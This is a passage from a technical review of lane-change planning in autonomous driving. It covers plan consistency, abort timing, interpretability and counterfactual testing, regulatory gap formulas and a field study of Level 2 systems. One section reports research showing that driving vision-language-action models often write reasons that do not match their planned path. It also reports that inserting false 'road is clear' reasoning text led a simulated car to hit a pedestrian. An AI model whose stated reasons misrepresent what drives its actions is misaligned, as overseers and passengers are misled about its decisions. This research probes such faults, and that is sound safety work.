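The retrained MomAD is almost as consistent as MomADv2, so much of MomADv2's apparent gain over the published MomAD may come from differences in training. The same may be true of *ActWorld-JEPA* (2026), which reports 1.04, 1.31 and 1.60 metres at the same three horizons. StableDrive's advantage is more convincing because Liu and colleagues compared it with a version of MomAD they had trained themselves.

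*CodeWAM* (2026) uses the previous plan later in the process, as a reference for evaluating candidate plans. In one driving sequence, its planned speeds remained compatible over three updates, while those of two other planners exceeded the benchmark's limit for inconsistency. This comparison, too, is of plans rather than a car's movements.

Average TPC can hide the flips that matter most. An average of 0.7 metres could mean that every plan shifts by 0.7 metres, or that one plan in five jumps 3.5 metres into another lane while the rest don't shift. The test also compares plans half a second apart, so in a car that makes ten plans a second, it would skip four out of every five, and the plan could flip and flip back unnoticed.

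The nuScenes test removes another possible source of flips. According to Liu and colleagues, the evaluator determines from the recording whether the human went left, right or straight, and uses only the planner's candidates for that command. A system driving on the road can't get the command this way, because the maneuver hasn't happened yet.

Lane changes are also scarce in the special test sets. Song and colleagues chose turns for their set, and Liu and colleagues chose speed changes and deliberately left out lane changes. A planner that does well on both sets could still waver between two lanes on a straight motorway.

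### The cost of holding to a plan

Tests of these planners show that committing too firmly to a plan can be dangerous. Liu and colleagues give an example from nuScenes in which MomAD carries an outdated plan forward. Its path is close to the human driver's for the first three seconds, then diverges, and at six seconds it overlaps another vehicle. StableDrive gives the old plan less weight and avoids the overlap.

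In the *MomADv2* experiments, merging old plans without checking them was worse than using none. The average collision rate over six seconds was 0.92 per cent without any history, 1.01 per cent with unchecked merging, and 0.76 per cent with full selection. Using more old plans doesn't necessarily help either. StableDrive's collision rate was 0.66 per cent with one previous plan, 0.83 per cent with two and 0.87 per cent with four, and its plans were also most consistent when it used only one.

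Two versions of a system can also have nearly equal TPC but differ in safety. On the set of speed changes, a partly developed version of StableDrive had a TPC of 1.24 metres at six seconds and a collision rate of 5.29 per cent. The final version had a TPC of 1.25 metres and a collision rate of 4.23 per cent. The set has only 189 scored samples, so the difference in collision rates amounts to about two samples.

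The differences are larger on the hard scenes of the NAVSIM v2 benchmark, where one of the comfort scores measures whether successive plans agree. In the first stage of that test, MomADv2's plans agree less than TransFuser's, scoring 51.0 against 79.1. MomADv2 still drives better overall, scoring 39.5 against TransFuser's 23.1, largely because it stays on the road more often.

The consequences of a late reaction during a lane change depend on when the gap closes. Suppose a car has started the five-second change when a fast vehicle appears behind it in the target lane. If the car aborts after one second, it has moved 33 centimetres. If it then pushes back with the same sideways force it started with, it drifts to about 64 centimetres before it starts to return. Its side began 80 centimetres from the line, so it never leaves its lane. If it waits one more second before aborting with the same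 force, it drifts to about 2 metres, and more than half of the car is in the other lane. In that extra second, a vehicle approaching 30 km/h faster comes 8 metres closer.

*Gating Before Commitment* shows how little time a planner can have to correct an error. It replays a crash in which a car on a two-lane road met an oncoming pickup, then steered across the centre line, left the road and rolled over. The original planner was not available, so the replay uses a substitute that reproduces the excursion. The simulated car leaves its permitted corridor 0.4 seconds after the pickup passes, which is enough time for about four plans at ten plans a second.

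Robots in general face the same trade-off. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, observes that replanning after every small motion can make a robot hesitate, while committing to a long sequence of actions slows its response to disturbances. It suggests committing for longer when motion is predictable and checking earlier when uncertainty is high or an action is irreversible. For a lane change, that would mean checking the gap most closely just before the car crosses the line.

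One compromise resembles the switching margins of rule-based planners. *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes a planner that chooses on which side to pass each obstacle. Each combination of sides is a mode, so two obstacles give four modes. The planner keeps its previous mode if that mode's cost is close enough to the lowest one. It gives rejected modes an infinite cost, so it cannot keep one, however large the margin. A lane-change planner could likewise give a lane change an infinite cost once the gap has closed.

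Another approach is to postpone the choice. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, describes planners that wait until a set branching time to commit to a mode, using information gathered in the meantime. Before a lane change, the car could match its speed to the next lane while staying in its own, which suits both staying and changing. If the gap closes, the car can stay in its lane without having to abort a lane change. Choosing the branching time is difficult, according to the review, and the car could miss a good gap by waiting too long.

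### Telling a justified abort from indecision

An abort is justified if continuing the lane change has become unsafe or pointless because something changed or came into view after it began. For example, a vehicle may have sped up in the target lane, or the driver may have entered a new destination. Indecision is a reversal with no such cause. The two can look identical in a record of the car's plans, because in both the trajectory jumps back by up to 3.5 metres.

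| What happens in the target lane | What the plan does | TPC | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap closes | reverses once, at once | high | justified abort |
| The gap closes | reverses once, a second later | high | justified but late |
| The gap closes | carries on | low | missed abort |
| Nothing relevant changes | reverses, perhaps several times | high | indecision |

The most dangerous of these cases gets the best TPC value. Telling the cases apart requires a record of the scene as well as the plans. For each moment, the record should include the gap and closing speed in the target lane, the lane markings and the navigation command. It should also include when each change in the scene became visible to the sensors, because a car can't react to a motorcycle that is still hidden behind a lorry.

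A measure should also record which lane every plan ends in. Engineers could then count reversals between lanes and ignore small adjustments within one. Repeated reversals can suggest indecision, since a car that aborts a lane change for a good reason should normally stay in its lane until the gap reopens. Even a single reversal can be indecision if the gap was suitable throughout.

For justified aborts, the most useful number is the reaction delay, the time from when the danger becomes visible to the first plan that turns back. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* recommends measuring it alongside success rates. Engineers should report it with the number of unprovoked reversals, because a planner can easily improve one by worsening the other. They also need to count missed aborts, which have no reaction delay and would otherwise be left out of the average.

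Perception errors make it harder to judge whether an abort was justified. If the car aborts a lane change because its software detected a vehicle that wasn't there, the decision was reasonable given that detection but unnecessary. An independent record, such as one from additional sensors, can show what was in the target lane, but not what a pure end-to-end policy perceived there.

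## Finding out why the car changed lanes

A car on a motorway follows a slow lorry and then moves into the left lane. The policy may have changed lanes to overtake, to take the left fork on its route two kilometres ahead, for both reasons, or because of a shadow. Anyone on board would say the car moved to overtake, but that explanation is correct only if the car would have acted differently without the slow lorry.

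To show that a factor caused a decision, an engineer has to change only that factor and see whether the decision changes or becomes less likely. An explanation that fits what happened isn't enough, because several explanations may fit equally well. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for models that reason in words. Recorded output can show that a model's reasons match its action, but only an intervention can show that those reasons produced the action.

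### Maps of influential image regions

A saliency map is a heat map laid over the camera image. In a common version, software calculates for each pixel how much the score for changing lanes would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter. Pixels with a large effect appear hot. Another version covers one patch of the image at a time and records how much the score changes.

These maps are good at exposing crude shortcuts. In the earlier example of a network that brakes when a dashboard light comes on, a hot spot on the dashboard would show engineers the problem. The maps are less helpful with the lorry, because a hot spot there doesn't show whether the policy responded to the lorry's speed, its size or the shadow beside it. A viewer who already believes the overtaking explanation will take the hot spot as proof. A good lane change also depends partly on the empty gap on the left,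 which looks like plain tarmac, and on the route and the car's own speed, which aren't in the image.

A saliency map can miss the true cause. Suppose the score for changing lanes rises with the visual evidence for a lorry until it reaches a maximum of 1. If the evidence is far above the level needed to reach that maximum, making a pixel slightly brighter doesn't change the score. The map then marks the lorry as unimportant, even though removing it would bring the score down to zero.

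### Readouts of internal representations

Engineers can also examine the thousands of intermediate numbers the network produces as it processes a scene. A small second model, called a probe, can learn to predict something from these numbers, such as whether a vehicle occupies the left lane. If the probe succeeds, the numbers contain that information, but the network may not have used it. TransFuser, for example, encoded where the road went while its planner cut the corner.

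Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, looked for such information without deciding in advance what to look for. They built a small driving policy that uses one camera and trained a sparse autoencoder on it. The autoencoder re-expresses the policy's intermediate numbers as a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, in the hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing. Many features tended to switch on together, forming four groups: left turns, right turns, slow straight driving and fast straight driving.

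The groups revealed whether the route went left, right or straight on with 98.3 per cent accuracy. High accuracy is unsurprising here, because the policy receives the route as an input. The accuracy was 99.8 per cent for straight driving, 92.9 for left turns and 86.4 for right turns. These figures imply that the route went straight in between 78 and 89 per cent of the scenes, so always answering "straight" would have been that accurate.

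A more informative experiment combined 9,000 images with different routes and past motions. The route and the car's motion together accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in the features, independently of the image. The image accounted for 14 per cent by itself and another 18.5 per cent in combination with the other inputs. These shares depend on which routes and motions the researchers chose, but engineers could use a measurement like this to detect a policy that makes little use of the image.

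To find out whether the features affect driving, the researchers turned them up individually and measured the change in planned braking. They also edited images, for example by turning a green light red, and recorded which features responded. If a feature that responds to red lights makes the car brake, the two measurements should agree. They had the same sign in 61 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. The correlation was 0.172, so one measurement accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in the other. Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that some features that respond to an edit don't have a clear effect on braking. An engineer who saw a "slow lorry" feature activate before a lane change would therefore need to turn it down and check whether the car stayed in its lane.

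### Explanations in words

Vision-language-action models produce both text and a trajectory, and some of them write out their reasoning before they plan. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) presents one that explains its decision and then plans the next six seconds. The component that generates the trajectory receives the network's internal representations of both the text and the images, so the text can affect the driving.

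NVIDIA restricted the explanations it used for training so that annotators couldn't explain a move by something that happened afterwards. For a lane change, the annotated moment is half a second before the car starts to leave the centre of its lane, and the explanation may cite only evidence from the previous two seconds. But the annotators, some human and some AI models, were not driving the car. They inferred a reason from the recording, so the model learned to write the reason a careful observer would give.

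NVIDIA's software checks whether the model's planned path matches its written reasoning. It classifies the path by its steering and speed changes, and extracts the intended behaviour from the text. The plan gets 1 if both steering and speed match the text and 0 otherwise, including when the software can't interpret the text. Another AI model grades the reasoning from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the annotated explanation. The results below are for a small version of the model.

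| Training | Agreement score | Reasoning grade | Close encounters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.62 | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| With a reward for good reasoning | 0.53 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| With rewards for reasoning and agreement | 0.85 | 4.5 | 6.2 |
| With a further reward for safety | 0.83 | 4.4 | 3.7 |

Rewarding only good reasoning made the explanations more convincing but less accurate about what the car would do. In one of NVIDIA's examples, the explanation describes the car following the vehicle ahead and staying in its lane, but the path planned after training by imitation alone drifts into the next lane. After training that rewards agreement between the two, the path stays in the lane.

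A score of 0.85 is a clear improvement, though the model was trained on the same check. The score also measures only whether the text and the path agree. It could be high even if both followed from the same image and neither affected the other.

### Changing the words to see whether the driving changes

In *VLADriveBench*, a study from Uber, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a model that fits this description. They tested ORION, which answers questions about the scene before it plans, in the CARLA simulator. Its stated plan to speed up, slow down or hold its speed matched its action in 74 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the scene and the distance. For NVIDIA's newer Alpamayo-1.5, the match fell to 13 per cent as the car it was driving approached a stopped car.

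The researchers then replaced each model's text with other text. As a control, they put the model's original text back through the same procedure, which changed nothing. When they inserted text from a moment at which ORION had braked, its plan for the next three seconds became 0.44 metres shorter on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.85 metres. The text therefore affects ORION's driving, but apparently not through its meaning.

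Alpamayo-1.5 responded to the meaning of the inserted text. Text about a car that didn't exist made it cover 20.1 metres less in 5.9 seconds. With a real pedestrian near the kerb, the researchers kept inserting text that described the road as clear, and the car hit the pedestrian in all four trials. The car had always stopped when the model generated its own text. The same false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. Alpamayo-1.5 had the lower agreement of the two models, but it was the one whose reasoning affected its driving, which also made it vulnerable to false reasoning. It was trained on real images, not CARLA's, so it may have relied on text more than usual. Nguyen and colleagues at Uber treat the sizes of these effects as upper limits.

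On recordings of real driving, the effect was indeed modest. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) rewrote the decision in a model's text, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". They measured how far the planned path moved and subtracted the movement caused by paraphrasing the text. For Alpamayo-1.5, the difference averaged 0.64 metres, about 19 per cent of the 3.28 metres the path moved when they blanked out the cameras. A false explanation could therefore push the car off its path, but deleting the text moved the path only 5 millimetres further than paraphrasing it.

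AutoVLA (another of the four models tested) and ORION reacted more to missing or meaningless text than to a changed decision. The average effects were 15.7 and 3.3 per cent of the effect of blanking out the cameras.

The result most relevant to lane changes is that when Alpamayo-1.5's text described an upcoming move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected by chance. For Alpamayo-R1, an earlier released model, the path ended on the described side in 59 of 121 scenes. Manalu and colleagues describe Alpamayo-R1 as trained only by imitation, without the later stage that rewards agreement between text and path. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 66 of 74 scenes from the same collection of recordings.

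These counts may overstate the Alpamayo models' contradictions. The researchers judged whether the car went left or right by where its path ended, and they describe no correction for bends. Over 90 metres, a gentle bend with a radius of one kilometre shifts the end of the path by about 4 metres, which is more than the width of a lane. A car that moved slightly left on a road bending right would therefore count as a contradiction. Measuring the path from the centre of the lane would show whether the counts are too high.

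The same researchers also erased from the images the objects given as reasons in the models' text. The new text no longer mentioned those objects, so the explanations do depend on what the cameras show. But the new path did not always match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from a nudge to the right to a nudge to the left, while its path stayed almost the same. If such a car displays "moving left for the stopped lorry", the message is fair evidence that the network detected a lorry, but much weaker evidence that the lorry is why the car is moving.

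Training a planner to depend on its reasoning may be hard. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers trained one stage to write the reasoning and a second to plan from the inputs and that reasoning. The planner did well, but its performance dropped sharply when the researchers removed background information that the model had received as text. It had been relying on that information even though the reasoning was available.

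### A counterfactual test behind a slow lorry

A counterfactual test changes one feature of a scene and checks whether the model's decision changes too. Asking a model about a hypothetical change tests how it reasons about a described event, rather than how it reacts when its cameras show one. *CausalDriveBench* (2026), for example, asks models whether they could have driven straight on if a parked truck had drifted half a lane towards them, and what path they would have taken.

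Suppose the car's target speed is 100 km/h, the lorry is doing 80 and the left lane is clear. The engineers restore the scene from just before the first plan that ended in the left lane. They decide in advance what counts as a lane change, such as a plan that puts the centre of the car over the line within five seconds. Then they run the unedited scene 20 times to see how repeatable the decision is. If the car moves left in 18 runs, they have a baseline and can start changing the scene.

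1. They remove the lorry, including its shadow and reflections, and leave the road and the other traffic as they were.
2. They put the lorry back and raise its speed to 100 km/h. A single image doesn't show speed, so they have to move the lorry in every frame.
3. They restore the original speed and replace the route through the left fork with one that goes straight on.
4. They restore the route and alter details that shouldn't matter, such as the shadow of a bridge or the colour of a distant car.

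| Change | If the car now stays in its lane | If it still moves left |
|---|---|---|
| No lorry | the lorry contributed to the move | something else was enough, perhaps the fork |
| Faster lorry | the policy responds to being held up | the lorry's speed was not needed, which may mean a shortcut or another reason |
| Different route | the fork contributed to the move | something else was enough, perhaps the lorry |
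| Different shadow or colour | the policy uses an irrelevant detail, or the decision was nearly tied | the detail was not needed, as one would hope |

Changing one thing at a time can fail when either of two causes is enough to make the car change lanes. If the slow lorry and the fork are two such causes, the car still moves left when only the lorry is removed or only the route is changed, and an engineer might conclude that neither matters. Making both changes together would keep the car in its lane, which would show that either cause was enough. Testing every combination of four features takes 16 versions of the scene, or 320 runs at 20 runs each.

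If the car moves left in 18 of 20 runs with the lorry and 4 of 20 without it, the lorry clearly matters, but a drop from 12 to 9 could easily be chance, since the standard error of that difference is about three runs. When the scores for staying and moving are nearly equal, almost any edit can change the car's decision, so engineers should record how far each edit shifts those scores as well as whether the car changes lanes. If removing a shadow shifts the scores as much as removing the lorry, the lorry is a poor explanation for the lane change.

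Further edits can test the causes that come from training. If the car keeps moving left in about 30 per cent of runs whatever the engineers change, the policy may have learned only how often drivers moved left, because the recordings left out their reasons. If the lane change disappears when the engineers put the car back in the centre of its lane and point it straight ahead, the car was probably continuing a drift. If the car moves left behind every lorry, fast or slow, with no fork ahead, that fits causal confusion, in which the policy reacts to the lorry rather than to its low speed. To confirm this, the engineers would have to check whether most lorries in the training data were slow.

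### Metamorphic testing

Engineers often can't say whether a car ought to overtake a particular lorry, so they have no correct answer to compare with its decision. Metamorphic testing doesn't need one, because it checks a relation that should hold between two decisions by the same policy. For example, changing the colour of a distant car shouldn't change the policy's choice of lane. If it does, the policy has a fault, even if either lane would have been acceptable.

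The relation has to be right. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) includes a relation under which a car avoiding an obstacle should keep its steering unchanged when more road users appear. That is sensible if the added vehicle is far behind, but wrong if it has just filled the gap on the left. A relation for lane changes would have to specify where the test may add a vehicle.

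In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) took real images with a pedestrian near the car's path and either erased the pedestrian, which should matter, or darkened the image to resemble night, which they considered irrelevant. All six released policies failed, because erasing the pedestrian moved each policy's plan, on average, only 0.23 to 0.47 times as far as darkening the image did. In a second set of 246 scenes, erasing the pedestrian had the larger effect in only 4 to 23 per cent, depending on the policy.

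The car was standing still in most of those scenes, so many needed no reaction. The researchers also ran the policies with the car's speed input set to 4 or 8 metres per second. This helped produce 787 cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the pedestrian would be. Including the pedestrian moved the plan by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of clearance in only 15 of those cases (1.9 per cent).

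Another check erased pedestrians who required no reaction, which should not have changed the car's plan. Five of the six policies scored below the researchers' threshold, which corresponds to a steady shift of about 11 centimetres. SimLingo did worst, with a score corresponding to about 41 centimetres. It had trained in simulation, so unfamiliar real images may explain part of its poor result.

Night is arguably relevant to how a car should drive. The 2025 study with the relation about extra road users also has a relation that requires a car to slow down at night. But three of the policies planned to go faster in the darkened images, DiffusionDrive by 37 per cent, which breaks both that relation and the one that treats night as irrelevant. Darkness can be a good reason not to overtake, so changing a shadow or a distant car's colour is a clearer test for lane changes.

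*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* reports a similar failure in models that choose among named manoeuvres. Hiding an object that should affect the decision changed the models' choice about as often as hiding one that should not. People changed their decisions only when the relevant object was hidden.

The number of faults such tests find also depends on who or what writes the relations. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to generate them and match them to recorded scenes. Across six driving systems, it produced violation rates up to 20.55 per cent higher than other ways of choosing the tests. Those rates measure how well the method finds faults, not how often a car fails in ordinary traffic.

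Yang and colleagues found that testing policies with irrelevant changes takes little data. Fourteen images were enough to show that darkening the image affected every policy more than the pedestrian did. Establishing whether a policy responded to danger at all took an estimated 57 to 1,326 images, because only scenes that call for a reaction can test it. The same should be true of lane changes, since engineers can alter a shadow in almost any scene but need a slow lorry and a clear left lane to test overtaking. These experiments were open-loop and didn't measure lane choice, so they don't show how often a shadow makes a car change lanes.

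### When the edit itself causes the response

Editing a lorry out of an image may leave a smear, and a policy trained without such smears might respond to it. The tester would then mistake the effect of the smear for the effect of removing the lorry.

To measure part of this problem, Yang and colleagues ran a separate object detector on their images. It found the pedestrian in every original, in 8.5 per cent of the images after removal and in 89.9 per cent after darkening. They also pasted retouched patches onto empty road, and the plans moved 5 to 17 per cent as much as when a pedestrian was removed. Retouching therefore explains a small part of the response to removal. It can't explain why darkening had the greater effect, because it would exaggerate the pedestrian's influence. The darkening is harder to defend because it changes brightness and colour and adds noise, and a policy that reacts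 to these changes might cope better with a real night.

Manalu and colleagues asked five people to rate three removal tools. The best scored 4.61 out of 5, partly because it also erased shadows and reflections. The researchers discarded images in which traces remained, such as the glow of a tail light. But that tool edits each image separately, so a policy that compares successive images might detect flicker that a person looking at one frame would miss. This matters when engineers change a lorry's speed.

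Even when the lorry is edited out of the images perfectly, they can still be inconsistent with the car's own motion. If the car slowed from 100 to 80 km/h behind the lorry, its speed record still shows the braking. Driving policies often rely heavily on the car's past motion, so the car might stay in its lane just because it appears to be slowing down. Engineers can run the edited scene twice, once with the original speed record and once with a record that stays at 100 km/h. They can also repeat the test in a simulator, leaving out the lorry from the start.

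## Measuring the safety and naturalness of a lane change

Even when engineers can't find out why a car changed lanes, they can measure how much room it left, how hard it made other drivers brake and how closely its movement resembled a human driver's. These measurements require only the positions and speeds of the vehicles, so they work equally well for rule-based planners and end-to-end policies.

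### Gaps and forced braking

A lane change most directly affects the new follower, the vehicle that ends up behind the car. Suppose a car at 100 km/h moves in 40 metres ahead of one at 130 km/h. The follower closes at 8.3 metres per second, so the time to collision is 4.8 seconds. The time gap, calculated from the follower's own speed, is 1.1 seconds.

Neither number tells an engineer how hard the follower has to brake. For that, engineers can calculate the steady braking that would bring the follower down to the car's speed just before the two touch:

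forced braking = Δ*v*² / (2 × (*s* − Δ*v* × *t*))

Here Δ*v* is the closing speed, *s* is the gap and *t* is the follower's reaction time, during which the gap keeps shrinking. With a reaction time of 1.4 seconds, the 40-metre gap requires gentle braking of 1.2 m/s². A 20-metre gap requires 4.2 m/s², slightly more than the safe limit that MOBIL typically uses. A 15-metre gap requires 10.4 m/s², more than most cars can manage.

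The braking recorded in a test may differ from this calculation because a real driver may react late, brake harder than necessary or steer away. Some researchers also treat high jerk, an abrupt change in acceleration, as a sign of greater risk, according to *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023).

### The critical distance in UN Regulation 171

UN Regulation 171, which applies to Level 2 systems in Europe and some other countries, sets a minimum gap for starting a lane change. Mattas, Vass and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes*, a study led by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, give the formula as:

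critical distance = Δ*v* × *t* + Δ*v*² / (2*a*) + *v* × *g*

The first term is the distance the follower closes while reacting, with *t* set to 1.4 seconds. The second is the distance it closes while braking at *a*, set to 3 m/s². The third is the gap that must remain afterwards, the distance the car changing lanes travels at speed *v* in time *g*, set to 1 second. If the car changes lanes at 100 km/h and the follower is travelling at 130 km/h, the terms are 11.7, 11.6 and 27.8 metres, so the car needs about 51 metres behind it.

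The table shows what happens in the same situation when the gap is shorter.

| Gap at the start (m) | Braking that preserves the one-second gap (m/s²) | Braking that just avoids contact (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 45 | 6.3 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 62.5 (impossible) | 1.2 |
| 20 | none is enough | 4.2 |

A car that starts its lane change with a 40-metre gap has broken the rule, but the follower can still avoid a collision by braking gently. A gap shorter than the critical distance therefore shows that the car used up a safety margin, and engineers need the last column to judge how close it came to a crash.

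The regulation's text on the EU law site EUR-Lex also allows a shorter reaction time of 0.4 seconds if the car has detected the full width of the approaching vehicle for at least a second before the manoeuvre starts. This reduces the critical distance in the example to about 43 metres. The wording suggests the car may already be moving sideways during that second. Mattas and colleagues measure the gap when the sideways movement begins, so their 51 metres and the regulation's 43 may apply to different moments. In the five-second lane change described earlier, the follower closes 13 metres in the 1.6 seconds the car takes to reach the line.

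If the car detects no vehicle behind it, it must assume that one is approaching from just beyond the range of its rear sensors, at the speed limit or 130 km/h, whichever is lower. On a road with a 130 km/h limit, a car doing 80 km/h would need a rear sensor range of about 60 metres to move into an apparently empty lane.

Carmakers have objected to such distances. In an industry proposal from about 2020, listed on the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs, they argued that an earlier version of the formula required gaps that don't usually occur in some traffic. They asked that each manufacturer be allowed to specify its own.

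The regulation for automated lane keeping covers the opposite case, in which another vehicle cuts in front of the automated car. According to slides by Ciuffo of the Joint Research Centre, the automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision exceeds Δ*v*/12 + 0.35 seconds when the other vehicle is 30 centimetres inside the lane, where Δ*v* is the closing speed in metres per second. This allows 0.35 seconds to react and then braking at 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 30 km/h, the threshold is 1.04 seconds, or 8.7 metres. If an automated car changes lanes 9 metres ahead of a follower closing at that speed, a collision is therefore avoidable under this rule, but the lane change is still extremely aggressive.

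### Easy, medium and hard cut-ins

The Fuzzy Safety Model, developed at the Joint Research Centre, simulates an attentive driver who sees another vehicle cut in. In earlier models in the regulations, the driver either does nothing or brakes fully. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), which proposed the model, argues that careful drivers often slow down gently in advance to avoid an emergency.

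The model first checks whether the other vehicle's sideways and forward motion could bring it into the driver's path. If so, it calculates two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how far the situation falls short of careful driving and one for how close a collision is. While the collision number is zero, braking rises in proportion to the first number, up to a comfortable 4 m/s². Once the collision number is above zero, braking can reach 6 m/s².

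Mattas and colleagues use this simulated driver to grade lane changes as easy, medium or hard for the new follower. In a medium case, the follower must slow moderately to keep a safe distance. In a hard case, only strong braking prevents a crash. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three levels and describes easy cases as those a comfortable response can handle.

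The grades depend on how realistic the simulated driver is. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested this driver model on 38 near-crashes from a large American study of everyday driving. In each one, a slower vehicle had cut in abruptly and the driver behind had braked in time. The study reconstructed the events, removed the driver's braking and let the model respond instead. With no response, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash. The model avoided all of these crashes, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 events, with a median lead of 0.7 seconds over all 38. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the human did, and once it braked for a vehicle still two lanes away.

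The model assumes a driver who brakes early and therefore less hard, so it may underestimate how difficult some lane changes would be for a real follower. A hard grade is more trustworthy, because even a driver who anticipated the cut-in quickly would have to brake hard. The model also assumes that the follower can only brake. Dona, Mattas and colleagues (2026) extended one of the regulatory models to let the follower steer into another lane, and found that this raised the standard most when the speed difference was large.

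Using another model could well change the verdict. Xiao and colleagues simulated collisions by making other vehicles drive into conflict with an automated car, then used three models to assess whether a competent driver in its place would have avoided them. The Fuzzy Safety Model would have avoided 88.7 per cent, a Japanese driver model 79.7 per cent and a model based on formal safe distances 97.1 per cent. All three would have avoided 73.8 per cent and none would have avoided 2.2 per cent, so the verdict on the remaining 24 per cent depends on the choice of model.

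### The Interstate 24 experiment

In autumn 2024, Mattas and colleagues spent a week testing six cars with recent Level 2 systems on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. They used a four-mile section where 276 cameras record the traffic. Each car carried a safety driver, at least one passenger taking notes, a precise positioning system and three cameras. Five of the cars, labelled A to E, could change lanes there when the driver requested it. Car D could also suggest a change and wait for confirmation, and car E could start one by itself. The sixth car's lane-change function did not work on that stretch of road.

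The researchers identified 692 lane changes, including manual ones. For the five cars with a working lane-change assistant, they compared how sideways speed varied during each assisted change. Each system moved its car in much the same way every time, regardless of forward speed or whether the driver or the system started the change. Human drivers varied more. The researchers then fitted each car's sideways speed with a smooth curve that rises to a peak and falls.

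| Car | Peak sideways speed (m/s) | Time to reach the peak (s) | Time from peak to finish (s) | Peak sideways acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.77 | 4.2 | 5.9 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.91 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 0.42 |
| D | 1.34 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 0.80 |
| E | 0.87 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 0.39 |

The accelerations in the last column come from the fitted curves. All are far below the 1.5 m/s² that Regulation 171 allows a lane change to add to the acceleration from the road's curvature. The curves run longer than the reported durations (about 5 seconds for car D and 7 seconds or more for the others), probably because they include the slow start and finish.

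Four of the five systems moved sideways more gently than the human drivers, while car D moved sideways faster than most of the human drivers. The safety drivers rotated between cars, and neither they nor the passengers complained that car D felt uncomfortable or unsafe. Car E more often took a long time to change lanes when it started the change itself than when its driver requested it. Mattas and colleagues suggest this was because its developer had to allow time for the driver to notice the change.

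The safety analysis covered the 161 lane changes, manual and assisted, in which another of the study's cars was less than 100 metres behind in the target lane. Only cars A, B and C had enough of these. All three systems and the human drivers sometimes started a lane change with less than the critical distance. Car C complied most often. These shortfalls broke no rule, because the American cars did not have to meet the regulation.

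The Fuzzy Safety Model classified one assisted lane change as hard. Car A had moved in so close that the driver behind braked at more than 3 m/s², the only time a follower braked that hard after an assisted change. People in the cars said at the time that it was unsafe, and the researchers decided not to repeat it on a public road. In many other cases the follower barely slowed, even though the gap was shorter than the critical distance. Drivers often tolerate a short gap for a while after someone moves in front of them.

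Members of the research team drove the follower cars, and in some tests one deliberately drove close to where the other car would change lanes. The shortfalls therefore can't show how often these systems leave too little room in ordinary traffic. A single hard case can't establish a reliable rate either, but it does prove that a system on sale could accept such a gap.

Mattas and colleagues argue that car A probably does the same elsewhere, because its behaviour is "quite deterministic". Their measurements support this for the sideways movement but not for the decision to change lanes, since a car could follow the same curve every time and still start at different moments. In a requested change, the driver has already made most of that decision, and the system only has to accept or reject the gap. To test the decision, the researchers would have had to recreate the same traffic many times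 and record whether the car changed lanes.

The experiment also leaves out much of what makes lane changes unpredictable. The researchers excluded movements under three metres, which removed most sensor noise but may also have removed aborted changes. Car E, the only one that started changes by itself, was missing from the safety analysis. Mattas and colleagues don't name the cars or say which, if any, use an end-to-end policy, so the results can't be used to judge whether learned systems change lanes more or less safely than others.

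### Comparing lane changes with human driving

The simplest test of naturalness is to compare a car's lane changes with a large set of human ones. Engineers can measure how long each change took, how strongly the car accelerated sideways and how much room it left, and then check where those values fall in the human range. They also need to check combinations of values, because quick movements and short gaps may each be common, while a quick movement into a short gap on a fast road is rare. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) used 414,770 recorded cut-ins to estimate how often each combination of distance and closing speed occurs.

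An automated car's lane changes do not need to vary as much as human drivers' do. The systems on Interstate 24 were more uniform than the human drivers, which could make them easier to anticipate. Several styles can also be acceptable. *A Large-Language-Model Supported Personalized Driving Framework for Lane Change in Highway Scenarios* (Bi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts one planner to produce aggressive, normal and conservative lane changes to suit different preferences. A naturalness score should therefore accept a range of values rather than penalise every departure from the average.

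The choice of recordings affects the result. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, compared Waymo's popular driving dataset with their own helicopter footage of driverless taxis in Phoenix. For lane changes, they used dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses the timing of two movements to find how well their shapes match. The taxis' behaviour fell outside the range in Waymo's data, which contained too few short gaps and too little abrupt braking.

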